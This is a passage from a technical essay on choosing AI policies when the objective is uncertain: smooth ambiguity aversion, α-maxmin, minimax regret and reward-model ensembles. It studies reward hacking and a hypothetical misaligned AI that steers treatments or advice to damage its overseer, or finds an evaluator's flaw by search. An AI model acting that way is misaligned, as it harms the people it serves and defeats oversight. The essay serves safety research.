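Here *c*⁽ʲ⁾ is the *j*th candidate set of hidden costs and μ*ⱼ* is its probability. Economists call μ a *second-order prior* because in their version it assigns probabilities to probability distributions. The agent first averages over its own random draw to find the policy's value under each objective. It then applies the increasing function φ to each value and averages the results.

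If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected value. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as values rise, a loss under one objective outweighs an equal gain under another that is equally likely, and the agent is ambiguity-averse. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that as φ becomes more and more concave, the ranking of policies approaches the max-min ranking over all the objectives with positive probability. The smooth model therefore covers the range from expected value, which takes the probabilities at face value, to max-min, which uses them only to determine which objectives are possible.

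Their axioms describe someone who maximizes expected utility both for bets with known odds and for bets on which probability distribution is right. The person may be more averse to risk in the second kind of bet, and the function φ measures that extra aversion. A concave φ means the person considers the information behind μ "less hard" than the stated odds of a lottery.

The model's main practical advantage is that it separates μ from φ. A max-min agent with a larger error set may know less or may be more cautious, and an observer can't tell which from its choices. In the smooth model, engineers can estimate μ from audits while the people responsible for the system decide how cautious φ should be. The best policy is also fairly easy to compute. Each policy's value under a given objective is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the whole expression is concave when φ is concave, and standard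 optimization software can find its maximum.

### Why the exponential function is special

The usual choice is φ(*v*) = −exp(−*a*·*v*), where a larger *a* means more aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues show that, apart from a straight line, this is the only function for which adding the same amount to every value never changes a choice. With the four equally likely states and φ(*v*) = ln *v*, by contrast, the agent chooses D 87 per cent of the time. If every score rose by 100, it would choose D with certainty, even though the differences between the options would stay the same.

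The exponential function also gives the same ranking as an entropy penalty on the prior, as Hansen and Sargent point out. Write *Vⱼ* for a policy's value under objective *j*. Then

$$-\frac1a\log\sum_j\mu_j e^{-aV_j}=\min_P\Big\{\sum_jP_jV_j+\frac1a\sum_jP_j\log\frac{P_j}{\mu_j}\Big\}$$

The left side increases whenever the smooth model's value does, so both rank policies identically. The right side is the multiplier rule of the previous section with ξ = 1/*a*. To see why the two are equal, let *Z* be the sum on the left and try the distribution

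$$P^*_j=\frac{\mu_j\,e^{-aV_j}}{Z}$$

For this distribution, log(*Pⱼ*/μ*ⱼ*) equals −*aVⱼ* − log *Z*. The penalty then cancels the average value and leaves −(log *Z*)/*a*, which is the left side. For any other *P*, the total is larger by 1/*a* times the relative entropy of *P* from *P*\*.

An agent with an exponential φ therefore acts as if it had shifted its prior toward the objectives under which its chosen policy does badly.

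### Four equally likely flaws

With the four equally likely states, a policy that picks D with probability *p* and C otherwise is worth 6 + 4*p* if the cost is on A or B, 3.33 + 6.67*p* if it is on C, and 6 − 4*p* if it is on D. A and B never enter the mixture. The best *p* depends on *a*:

| *a* | D | C | Average value over the four states | Value in the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.16 | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
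| 0.2 | 84% | 16% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 57% | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 28% | 72% | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Very large | 25% | 75% | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The last row shows the quantilizer, which the agent's choices approach even though the agent isn't given the max-min rule. Most of the change happens between *a* = 0.16 and *a* = 0.5. At *a* = 1 the agent acts on a shifted prior of 60 per cent for a flaw in D, 30 per cent for one in C and 5 per cent each for A and B, which makes C and D equally good.

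The agent stops hedging if it applies φ to each option before averaging over its coin, because it then takes the best single option. At *a* = 1 the best option is C, which is as good as a sure 4.53, compared with 3.39 for D. The agent chooses D with certainty when *a* is below about 0.43 and C with certainty above that. As with the max-min rule, averaging over the coin first makes sense when the flaw is already in place.

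### Learning a distribution of rewards

Machine-learning researchers have built agents with a distribution over reward functions since well before the current language models. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derived the distribution from the proxy itself. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. A designer is likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind, so the probability of writing a proxy *r̃* when the true objective is *r*\* is

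$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\times\text{average true reward of the behaviour } \tilde r \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

where β measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective. If the training environment contained no lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. They remain equally plausible, even though the designer wrote the one that ignores it.

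Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an agent that maximizes average reward over this distribution ignores the uncertainty, because it behaves as if the mean reward function were certain. They therefore drew samples from the distribution and planned for the worst one. Their robot crossed a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. In the test, 5 per cent of the squares were lava, which the proxy didn't penalize. Robots that planned for the worst sample entered the lava much less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. The advantage was smaller when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains.

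Taking the worst sample separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, because each sample then has to show the danger of only one kind of terrain. One weakness of planning for the worst sample is that the number of samples controls how cautious the agent is. If a flaw has a probability of 5 per cent, ten samples miss it about 60 per cent of the time. Applying a smooth φ to the same samples would let designers set the caution directly, and more samples would only make the result more accurate.

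*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later built on the same idea and describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible objectives. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

### Ensembles of reward models

With language models, developers often train several reward models on the same task and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They have combined the scores in three main ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from one formula. For each answer, it replaces the reward *r* with

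$$-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is the exponential rule with *a* = 1/β. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

Suppose four reward models score the options in the example, and each places the whole hidden cost on a different option. With β = 1, the rules value C and D as follows:

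| Rule | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.33 | 8.00 |
| Exponential formula | 4.53 | 3.39 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 4.44 | 0.00 |
| Lowest score | 3.33 | 2.00 |

The variance rule gives D a value of 0, although no reward model scores it below 2. Hahami and colleagues warn about this problem when β is small. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of reward models is too few to estimate anything beyond the mean and variance reliably. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 per cent with five models.

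All these rules work on one answer at a time, so they correspond to applying φ before averaging over the coin. They can't account for the fact that C and D fail under different objectives, which is why the 31/69 mixture is better than C alone. Language models trained this way still randomize, but only because of the separate penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. To benefit from mixing answers, developers would have to compute each reward model's average score for a whole policy before applying φ.

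An ensemble also fails if its members share an error. If all four reward models overrated D by 8, their scores would agree perfectly and the agent would choose D under every rule in the table. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensemble members did share failures, and in which taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

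Heavy tails cause a different problem for the exponential rule. If an option's hidden cost has a power-law tail, the average of exp(*a* × cost) is infinite for every positive *a*. The rule then ranks that option below every option with a bounded cost, however good it usually is, and can't rank two options with power-law tails against each other. For these cases, Hahami and colleagues suggest rules based on quantiles, such as ranking options by the average of their worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

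Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a related penalty that needs only one reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use its error as a measure of uncertainty, which they call *caution*, and subtract it from the reward. The language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and they kept the one with the highest adjusted reward.

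On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing by reward alone reached 79.3 per cent accuracy at the best number of answers but fell to 71.5 per cent at 512. With the penalty, the figures were 82.6 and 81.1. Yu and colleagues then applied the same network, trained only on GSM8K, to two other sets of problems. Accuracy with 512 answers was:

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
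|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two unfamiliar tests, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. The penalty evidently helps, but much of the help may come from keeping the agent close to ordinary behaviour, as a policy penalty would, rather than from locating the reward model's errors. Typicality is an imperfect guide to those errors, because an unusual answer can be excellent and the reward model can overrate a typical one. The benefit also depended on the penalty's weight. In a separate GSM8K comparison, a weight of 0.2 raised final accuracy only from 71.2 to 72.5 per cent, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 81.0.

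*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) moves this kind of caution from the selection of answers into training, using uncertainty estimates from ensembles or from prompting a language model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that first learn from fixed data and then continue training on live feedback, using three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each, trained on resampled data. More conservative training in the first stage amplified reward hacking in the second, when the hacking came from answers unlike those in the reward models' training data. This is evidence against relying on a cautious starting point, but it doesn't show how an agent would do if it stayed cautious throughout.

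### Where the probabilities come from

The smooth model seems to require designers to put a trustworthy probability on every possible objective, but designers who can do that seem to have no ambiguity left to be averse to. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys a large body of theory about beliefs that no Bayesian prior can express, and a prior over priors seems to bring the missing prior back.

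Klibanoff and colleagues answer that people often have information of this middling quality. A manager who consults several experts gets a different probability from each and has some idea of how credible each one is. For a proxy, the experts could be engineers who suspect different flaws. The model also depends less on the exact probabilities than expected value does. At *a* = 1, the agent picks D 42 per cent of the time if a flaw in D has a probability of 10 per cent, and 21 per cent of the time if that probability is 50 per cent. In both cases, the other three flaws share the remaining probability equally. As *a* grows, the agent's rate of picking D approaches 25 per cent in both cases.

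A more technical complaint is that the axioms assume preferences over bets on which distribution is right. Nobody can settle a bet on what the designers really wanted if the designers themselves don't know. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, removed the need for such bets by deriving the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts. But they study a decision maker who believes that data could eventually reveal the true distribution. That assumption seems to fit a bug in an evaluation program, which a thorough audit would expose, but it doesn't fit an intention that was never definite.

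### How cautious to be

The theory doesn't determine *a*. To choose it, designers could ask themselves a question like the one about Ellsberg's urn: what sure value would they accept in place of a policy worth 8 under one objective and 12 under another that is equally likely? Someone who answers 9 has an *a* of about 0.6 and in the example would choose D 38 per cent of the time.

Such answers may not be stable. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, cites experiments in which people became less ambiguity-averse as they became better off, a pattern that an exponential φ can't reproduce. Ozbek also notes that the change could come from people's beliefs instead of their attitude to ambiguity, and shows how carefully chosen comparisons between acts could separate the two. An artificial agent needn't copy the pattern, but designers who set *a* by answering a question about small stakes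 might answer differently about large ones.

Hansen and Sargent suggest a different check. For each level of caution, the designers can work out the shifted prior on which the agent would act and ask whether they find it believable. In the example, the original prior gives a flaw in D a probability of 25 per cent, but any *a* large enough to move the agent away from D raises this to at least 55 per cent. As *a* grows without limit, the probability rises only to 62.5 per cent. Designers who find 55 per cent absurd should therefore let the agent take D. If they find it believable, they have little reason to object to the slightly higher probabilities that larger values of *a* imply.

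### Objectives with zero probability

If the prior gives a flaw in D no weight, the agent chooses D with certainty however large *a* is. An exponential agent only multiplies the prior weight of each objective by some factor, so a weight of zero stays zero. With a weight of one in a million, the agent would begin to hedge once *a* passed 1.75. Designers who leave out a flaw because it seems negligible can therefore prevent the agent from hedging against it.

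A longer list helps but can't solve the problem. Hansen and Sargent explain that even a very flexible prior over an infinite range of models must give zero probability to most of them, and so must every reweighted version of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, in practice, their method can't work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

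Hansen and Sargent propose doubting the listed models as well as the prior. In the example, suppose the prior puts equal weight on flaws in A, B and C, so that the agent would choose D outright. Adding the previous section's quadratic penalty around each listed objective, and then simply averaging over the list, lowers D's share to 43 per cent, with 55 per cent going to C and the small remainder to B. The agent hedges against an unlisted flaw in D because engineers rarely choose D, so the penalty allows large errors there. This protection comes from the trusted distribution γ, not from the prior.

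## Weighing the best case against the worst

Designers who distrust every probability they could write down can still relax the max-min rule. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed counting the best case as well as the worst. The Hurwicz rule needs the same error set $\mathcal{E}$ as max-min and one extra number, the weight η on the worst case. It picks the policy that maximizes

$$\eta\,\min_{c\in\mathcal{E}}V(\pi,c)+(1-\eta)\,\max_{c\in\mathcal{E}}V(\pi,c)$$

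With η = 1 this is max-min. With η = 0 the agent assumes that everything will turn out as well as it could.

### A smaller allowance for error

In the four-option example the proxy never understates an option, so the best case for any policy is no hidden cost at all. The policy then earns its average proxy score. The worst case subtracts *k* times the policy's largest ratio π*ᵢ*/γ*ᵢ*, as in the derivation of the quantilizer. The weighted sum is therefore

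$$\sum_i\pi_i s_i-\eta k\,\max_i\frac{\pi_i}{\gamma_i}$$

This is the max-min formula with η*k* in place of *k*. A Hurwicz agent still follows a quantilizer, but it acts as if the average hidden cost were at most η*k*.

Max-min recommends D when the limit is below 0.2 and the 75/25 mixture of C and D when the limit is between 0.2 and 1. With *k* = 0.4, D is worth 10 − 8η and the mixture is worth 7 − 2η. Both are worth 6 at η = 0.5, and the mixture is better above that. Designers who lean towards the worst case can therefore choose the mixture without settling on an exact η.

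The agent's behavior depends only on the product η*k*, so an observer can't infer η from its choices without knowing *k*. An agent with η = 0.75 and *k* = 0.4 behaves exactly like a max-min agent with *k* = 0.3. If a team lowers *k* because the worst case seems far-fetched, then sets η to 0.5 for the same reason, it discounts the error twice.

If the proxy can also understate any option by up to *b*, the effective limit becomes η(*k* + *b*). With *b* = 1, the 75/25 mixture is best for any η between 0.14 and 0.71, and above 0.71 the agent also gives B some probability. The agent becomes more cautious because understatement raises every policy's best case by the same 1 point but allows larger overstatements in the worst case. If understatement has no limit, every policy has an infinite best case and the rule gives no usable ranking.

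### The α-maxmin model

Hurwicz's rule looks at single states. Its descendant, the α-maxmin model, looks at a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions over the states:

$$J(f)=\eta\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\int u(f)\,dP+(1-\eta)\,\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\int u(f)\,dP$$

Economists usually write α for η, the weight on the worst case. The α-maxmin and Hurwicz rules agree if the set of distributions includes every distribution over the error set, but they can disagree when the designers have partial knowledge of the odds. Suppose the proxy values D at 10 and is either exact or 8 too high, and the designers are sure that the chance of the error is between 10 and 30 per cent. D's expected value then lies between 7.6 and 9.2, so an α-maxmin agent prefers it to C, which is worth 6, at any weight. A Hurwicz agent ignores the odds and considers only D's worst and best values, 2 and 10, so it prefers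 C once η exceeds 0.5.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, wanted to separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how much they dislike it. They kept the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min theorem except uncertainty aversion, a preference for hedging. They call one act *unambiguously* preferred to another if the preference survives mixing both with any third act, in any proportion. This relation yields a set of distributions, which they interpret as the perceived ambiguity. The person's value for each act is then a weighted average of its worst and best expected utility over that set. The weight can vary from act to act, but it must be the same for two acts whose expected utilities put the distributions in the same order.

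A single weight for all acts requires further axioms. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) proved in *The α-MEU model* that, with finitely many states, an α-maxmin chooser satisfies these axioms only if the weight is 0 or 1. Designers with a short list of candidate objectives therefore can't use them to justify a weight in between.

Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave different axioms that cover every fixed weight except one half. He also showed that the same preferences can fit a whole interval of weights, each with its own set of distributions. In his three-state example, a weight of 3/4 and a ball of distributions with radius 1/8 produce the same choices as max-min with a ball of radius 1/16. The same difficulty arises with η and *k*.

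### When mixing gives away the upside

Randomizing raises a policy's worst case when its options fail in different states, but it can also lower the best case if they do well in different states. That didn't happen above because zero hidden cost was the best state for all four options.

Suppose an audit clears A and B and establishes that the full hidden cost is on either C or D. The 75/25 mixture is still a perfect hedge, worth 5 either way, while D is worth 10 or 2. At η = 0.6, D scores 5.2 and the mixture 5, so the agent chooses D with certainty. Under the original error set, it preferred the mixture, which scored 5.8 to D's 5.2. The preference changed because the audit lowered the mixture's best case from 7 to 5 and left D's at 10. The agent now mixes only if η, the weight on the worst case, is above 0.625.

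Even an extremely cautious agent can refuse to randomize. Suppose two rewrites, X and Y, are both worthless if they share a certain flaw. If they don't, one is worth 10 and the other nothing, but nobody knows which. Under the Hurwicz rule, with weight η on the worst case, each rewrite is worth 10(1 − η). A fair coin toss between them is worth nothing in the worst case and 5 in the best, so its value is 5(1 − η). At η = 0.9, the agent values each rewrite at 1 and the coin toss at 0.5. It is indifferent only when η = 1, which is the pure max-min rule.

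### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

Fudenberg and Liang apply the Hurwicz rule to a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares the designer's objective. As described earlier, the designer gains 1 from each treatment that works and loses 1 from each that doesn't. The designer sorts patients into groups, such as age bands, and knows the share *p* of each group that would benefit. The AI also sees data on individual patients, such as scans or clinical notes, but the designer doesn't know how these data relate to benefit.

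The designer has two controls. The *treatment rate* is the share of each group that the AI must treat, though the AI chooses which patients. *Input restrictions* limit how informative the data can be by requiring that the chance that treatment helps a patient, given what the AI sees, lie between a floor and a ceiling. The ambiguity set contains every joint distribution of groups, data and benefit that fits the known shares and these limits. The designer sets both controls, nature picks a distribution from the set, and the AI, which knows that distribution, decides whom to treat. Nature and the AI both maximize the designer's payoff in the best case and both minimize it in the worst case.

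For fixed input restrictions, the undominated pairs of worst and best payoffs in a group form a straight line. At one end, the designer ignores the AI and treats everyone or no one, depending on whether *p* is above one half. At the other, the designer sets the rate that gives an aligned AI the most scope. Because the Hurwicz rule is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, one end of the line is always optimal. In each group, the designer therefore either relies on the AI or ignores it, and doesn't need to randomize.

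Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit from treatment (*p* = 4/9) and the designer has η = 5/8. If the designer places no limits on the data and has the AI treat 400 patients, an aligned AI chooses the 400 who would benefit and scores 400, while a misaligned one chooses 400 who wouldn't and scores −400. The weighted value is −100, which is worse than treating no one. No other treatment rate beats treating no one either, because without input restrictions each point gained in the best case means a point lost in the worst case.

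If the data can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but none whose chance of benefiting is below one third, the designer has the AI treat 150 patients. In the best case all 150 benefit, for a payoff of 150. In the worst case a misaligned AI picks patients with a one-in-three chance, so 50 benefit and 100 don't, for a loss of 50. The weighted value is 0.375 × 150 − 0.625 × 50 = 25, the highest of any design at that weight.

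The limits have to be asymmetric. With a floor of one third and a ceiling of two thirds, the best rate for an aligned AI is 300 patients. At that rate, an aligned AI earns 100, a misaligned AI loses 100, and the weighted value is −25. The ceiling makes the AI less able to tell who would benefit, so an aligned AI selects patients less precisely and the designer has to treat more people for less gain.

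For a group with *p* below one half, the ceiling should always be 1. If the floor is ℓ, the treatment rate is (*p* − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ) and the weighted value per patient is

$$\frac{p-\ell}{1-\ell}-2\eta\,(p-\ell)$$

Raising the floor makes each mistake less harmful but shrinks the number of patients the AI can help. The two effects balance at

$$\ell=1-\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2\eta}}$$

If the formula gives a negative number, the designer sets no floor. If it gives *p* or more, the designer ignores the AI. For the group of 900:

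| Weight on worst case, η | Floor | Patients treated | Payoff, aligned AI | Payoff, misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 400 | 400 | −400 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 229 | 229 | −112 |
| 0.625 | 33% | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| 0.75 | 39% | 78 | 78 | −17 |
| 0.9 or more | none needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When most of a group would benefit, the designer instead treats nearly everyone and lets the AI choose whom to leave out. The data may identify patients who are certain not to benefit, but the ceiling stops a misaligned AI from finding patients who are certain to benefit. With *p* = 0.7 and η = 5/8, the ceiling is 75 per cent and the AI excludes 65 patients in every 1,000.

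Fudenberg and Liang also show that a designer should hand groups over to the AI in order of how close *p* is to one half, closest first. A floor cannot exceed *p*, so a group with a low *p* can't have a floor high enough to keep the losses from bad treatment decisions small. Their example has three age groups, in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients would benefit from treatment. Their formulas imply that the designer relies on the AI for all three groups when η is below 0.56, drops the third group at 0.56, drops the second at 0.71, and stops using the AI altogether at 0.9.

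### Limiting what the AI knows or what it can choose

A treatment rate, like a quantilizer's cut-off, limits how far the designer relies on a questionable source. In the four-option example, moving from D to the 75/25 mixture also trades the best case against the worst one for one, lowering the best from 10 to 7 and raising the worst from 2 to 5. Input restrictions change this trade-off. The closest equivalent in the example is an inspection that caps D's hidden cost at 4, which raises its worst case from 2 to 6 and leaves its best case at 10.

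Fudenberg and Liang's designer needs both controls. Without a fixed rate, a misaligned AI with unrestricted data could treat all 500 patients who wouldn't benefit. But the rate is much easier to enforce than the floor of one third, because anyone can count treated patients. The floor depends on a claim about what an AI could infer from its data, and a capable system may infer more than its designers think possible. If the floor didn't hold, a misaligned AI could pick 150 patients who wouldn't benefit, and the design's weighted value would drop from 25 to about −38, which is worse than ignoring the AI.

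Withholding information is harder still when the AI learns from a score. A program that writes kernels can't find a flaw by reading evaluation code it never sees, but a search that submits thousands of kernels may find the flaw by trial and error. Limiting how strongly the search can favour unusual kernels then protects the designers even if they have misjudged what the program knows.

### Advice from an AI that is usually truthful

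*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a person who asks an AI for advice but keeps the final decision. The AI reports its belief truthfully with a known probability *h* and otherwise may send any message. The person maximizes *h* times the expected payoff from truthful advice plus 1 − *h* times the payoff from the most damaging advice. This is close to Hurwicz's formula, except that the weight on the worst case is the probability that the AI is misaligned.

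Every optimal rule uses a *trust region*. The person accepts reports inside the region as they are and replaces any report outside it with a belief on the region's edge. This limits the response to extreme advice without randomizing.

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order further tests, and an AI reports the probability that the patient is sick. Half of all patients are sick, both kinds of mistake are equally costly, and the doctor and the AI each have independent information that makes every belief from 0 to 1 equally likely. The doctor should ignore the AI if *h* is one half or less. Above that, the lower end of the trust region is

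$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-h)(1+2h)}-(1-h)}{2h}$$

and the upper end is one minus this. The region runs from 36 to 64 per cent at *h* = 0.75, and from 8 to 92 per cent at *h* = 0.99. If the AI reports 95 per cent and the doctor's own evidence suggests 30, full trust would put the chance of illness at 89 per cent. With *h* = 0.75, the doctor reads the report as 64 per cent, arrives at 43 per cent and orders no tests.

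Bayes' rule also leads to clipping at 64 per cent against the most damaging adviser. In 1,000 cases, a truthful AI sends about 270 reports above 64 per cent, and about 222 of those patients are sick. A misaligned AI sends such reports in the 125 cases where it believes the patient is probably healthy, and about 31 of those patients are sick. In total, 253 of the 395 patients are sick, or 64 per cent. So the doctor has no reason to abandon the rule after seeing a report, whereas an agent that has drawn D from the 75/25 mixture would want to draw again.

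When missing an illness is the worse mistake, the trust region shifts upward, so the doctor accepts high reports more readily and becomes more sceptical of low ones.

With only two possible actions and no private information, the agent should either follow the advice fully or ignore it. In the four-option example, suppose each option is equally likely to carry the whole hidden cost, and an adviser knows which one does. The agent would take C if the flaw is in D, and D otherwise. Following truthful advice earns 9 on average, following the most damaging advice earns 4.33, and ignoring the adviser and taking D earns 8. The agent should follow the advice only if *h* exceeds 0.79. Dworczak and Smolin show that much less trust can be enough when finer choices are available. If every change in belief altered the best action, this adviser would be worth hearing whenever *h* exceeded 0.25, because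 an adviser who names the flawed option more often than chance can't hide all its information.

### Can any weight be justified?

If η is read as the probability of misalignment, designers could investigate it, for instance by testing similar systems. This reading fits Dworczak and Smolin's adviser well, because the person in their model knows how informative the AI's evidence is. It fits Fudenberg and Liang's model less well, because their best case assumes both that the AI is aligned and that the data are useful. If the data were uninformative, an aligned AI required to treat 150 of the 900 patients would lose about 17. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that they tie the two uncertainties together and suggest separating them in future work.

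The probability reading fails when the flaw is already in place and doesn't depend on the agent's choice. If four flaws are equally likely, the 75/25 mixture is worth 6 on average, which matches the Hurwicz value at η = 0.5, while D is worth 8, which matches η = 0.25. No single weight gives both figures, because the worst case in the error set is a different event for each policy. D does worst only when the entire loss falls on D, but the mixture does equally badly whether the loss falls on C or D.

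The axioms do not determine the weight either. Hartmann's two new axioms both include the weight η, so they describe only what a chooser with a given η must accept. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. If one plan is worth 10 under 99 of 100 candidate objectives and 2 under the other, and a second plan is worth 2 under those 99 and 10 under the other, the Hurwicz rule ranks them equally at every weight. Designers who find that absurd have some sense of which objectives are more likely, and the smooth model would let them use it. Designers whose only objection is that max-min is too cautious could instead minimize regret, which requires no weight.

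Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose a criterion that avoids choosing a weight for as long as possible. It ranks one option above another only if both its worst and its best case are better, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. They show that completing this partial ranking under standard conditions leads back to the α-maxmin model. In the original four-option example, the criterion ranks the 75/25 mixture (5 to 7) above C (3.33 to 6), but leaves the mixture and D (2 to 10) unranked. Designers may find it easier to choose between those last two ranges than to pick a value of η in the abstract.

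## Minimizing regret

A policy's *regret* under a given objective is its shortfall from the best available option under that objective. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret over the error set is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{c\in\mathcal{E}}\ \Big\{\max_i\,(s_i-c_i)-V(\pi,c)\Big\}$$

Minimax regret uses the same error set as max-min and needs no weight like Hurwicz's η. It goes back to a 1951 article in which Savage criticized the worst-case rule. According to lecture slides from cemmap, a British econometrics research centre, Savage called the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" and stressed that minimax regret is not. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that Savage suggested the regret rule but did not endorse it.

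In the four-option example, a policy's regret is always largest in one of the extreme states. For policies that use only C and D, three states are enough:

| Policy | Regret, no hidden cost | Regret, all on C | Regret, all on D | Largest regret | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D 100% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| D 62.5%, C 37.5% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| D 25%, C 75% | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
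| C 100% | 4 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

An agent that picks D with probability *p* and C otherwise has a regret of 6.67(1 − *p*) if the whole loss falls on C and 4*p* if it falls on D. The two are equal at *p* = 62.5 per cent, where the regret is 2.5, the smallest maximum any policy can achieve. As with max-min, randomizing hedges only if the flaw is fixed before the agent draws its action.

### Why the rule is bolder than max-min

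Under max-min, D's score is 2, its value if it carries the whole cost. The best option in that state is C, worth 6, so the regret from choosing D is only 4. If C carries the cost, it is worth 3.33, while D would have earned 10. Max-min leaves out this missed gain, but minimax regret includes it and so also penalizes too much caution. An agent that must commit to a single option therefore chooses D under minimax regret and C under max-min.

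The minimax-regret mixture is optimal under the same 62.5/37.5 prior as the max-min mixture. Measuring regret instead of value shifts every policy's score in a given state by the same amount, so it can't change how a Bayesian ranks the policies. The two rules differ only in what they equalize across the two states, which is value for max-min and regret for minimax regret.

The bolder choice lowers the guaranteed value by 1.5 points. Regret also doesn't depend on absolute levels, so a fall from 100 to 96 counts the same as a fall from 4 to 0. Minimizing it therefore gives designers no protection from a disastrously low outcome when every option would have been nearly as bad.

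The regret rule also depends more on an accurate estimate of *k*, the limit on the average error. As *k* rises from 0.2 to 1, the max-min mixture doesn't change, but the regret rule's share of D falls from 100 to 40 per cent. If the proxy can understate an option without limit, every policy has unlimited regret, because an option that the agent neglects might be far better than it looks. The regret rule then can't rank the policies, while max-min still recommends imitating γ.

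### Evidence from other countries

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a choice with much the same structure. A government is deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tested. It has estimates of the effects in those countries but cares about the effect at home. That effect is *partially identified*, meaning that even unlimited data from abroad would only narrow it to a range, called the identified set.

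The assumption connecting the two is that the policy's effect can change by at most *L*, the *Lipschitz constant*, for each unit of difference between countries' characteristics. The effect in the nearest country is the proxy, the effect at home is the target, and the largest possible gap *g* between them is *L* times the distance between the countries. In a case modelled on real data, *L* is 2.5 and the nearest country is 7.5 units away, so *g* = 18.75.

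Suppose for now that the nearest country's effect is known to be exactly 10. The effect at home then lies between −8.75 and 28.75. If the government gives the policy to a share *a* of its population, its regret is 28.75(1 − *a*) at the top of the range and 8.75*a* at the bottom. These are equal at

$$a=\frac{28.75}{28.75+8.75}\approx 77\%$$

The 62.5 per cent for D came from the same calculation. D's advantage over C ranges from −4 to 6.67, and 6.67/(6.67 + 4) = 62.5 per cent. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the government has nothing to hedge and should adopt fully or not at all. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same pattern for treatment decisions where hidden factors may have biased the data.

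### What sampling noise changes

In practice the estimates from abroad contain sampling error, which Montiel Olea and colleagues assume is normally distributed. They test three standard criteria on this problem.

Statisticians often begin by discarding *inadmissible* rules. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Here that step discards nothing. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible, even one that adopts the policy only after terrible results abroad. Suppose another rule did at least as well in every state. When the effect abroad is compatible with either sign of the effect at home, the other rule can't adopt more often on average, which would hurt if the effect at home is negative, or less often, which would hurt if it is positive. The two rules must therefore have the same average adoption rate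 throughout a whole region of possible effects abroad. With normal noise, this is possible only if the rules are identical.

The result contrasts with the ordinary case of a noisy estimate of the home effect itself, where any rule other than a simple cut-off is inadmissible. It also depends on the noise. If the estimate could miss the true foreign effect by at most 1, and the foreign and home effects could differ by at most 1, any estimate above 2 would mean the policy is beneficial at home, so tossing a coin regardless of the data would be inadmissible.

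Max-min has the opposite problem, because it recommends keeping the status quo regardless of the data. If the status quo is worth 0, never adopting the policy guarantees 0. Any rule that sometimes adopts it has a negative expected value in some state, because normal noise can produce encouraging estimates even when the policy is harmful. The max-min agent in the four-option example avoids this problem only because its error set starts from proxy scores that it takes as given. If it also had to doubt every measurement, with no limit on the noise, it could end up ignoring the proxy.

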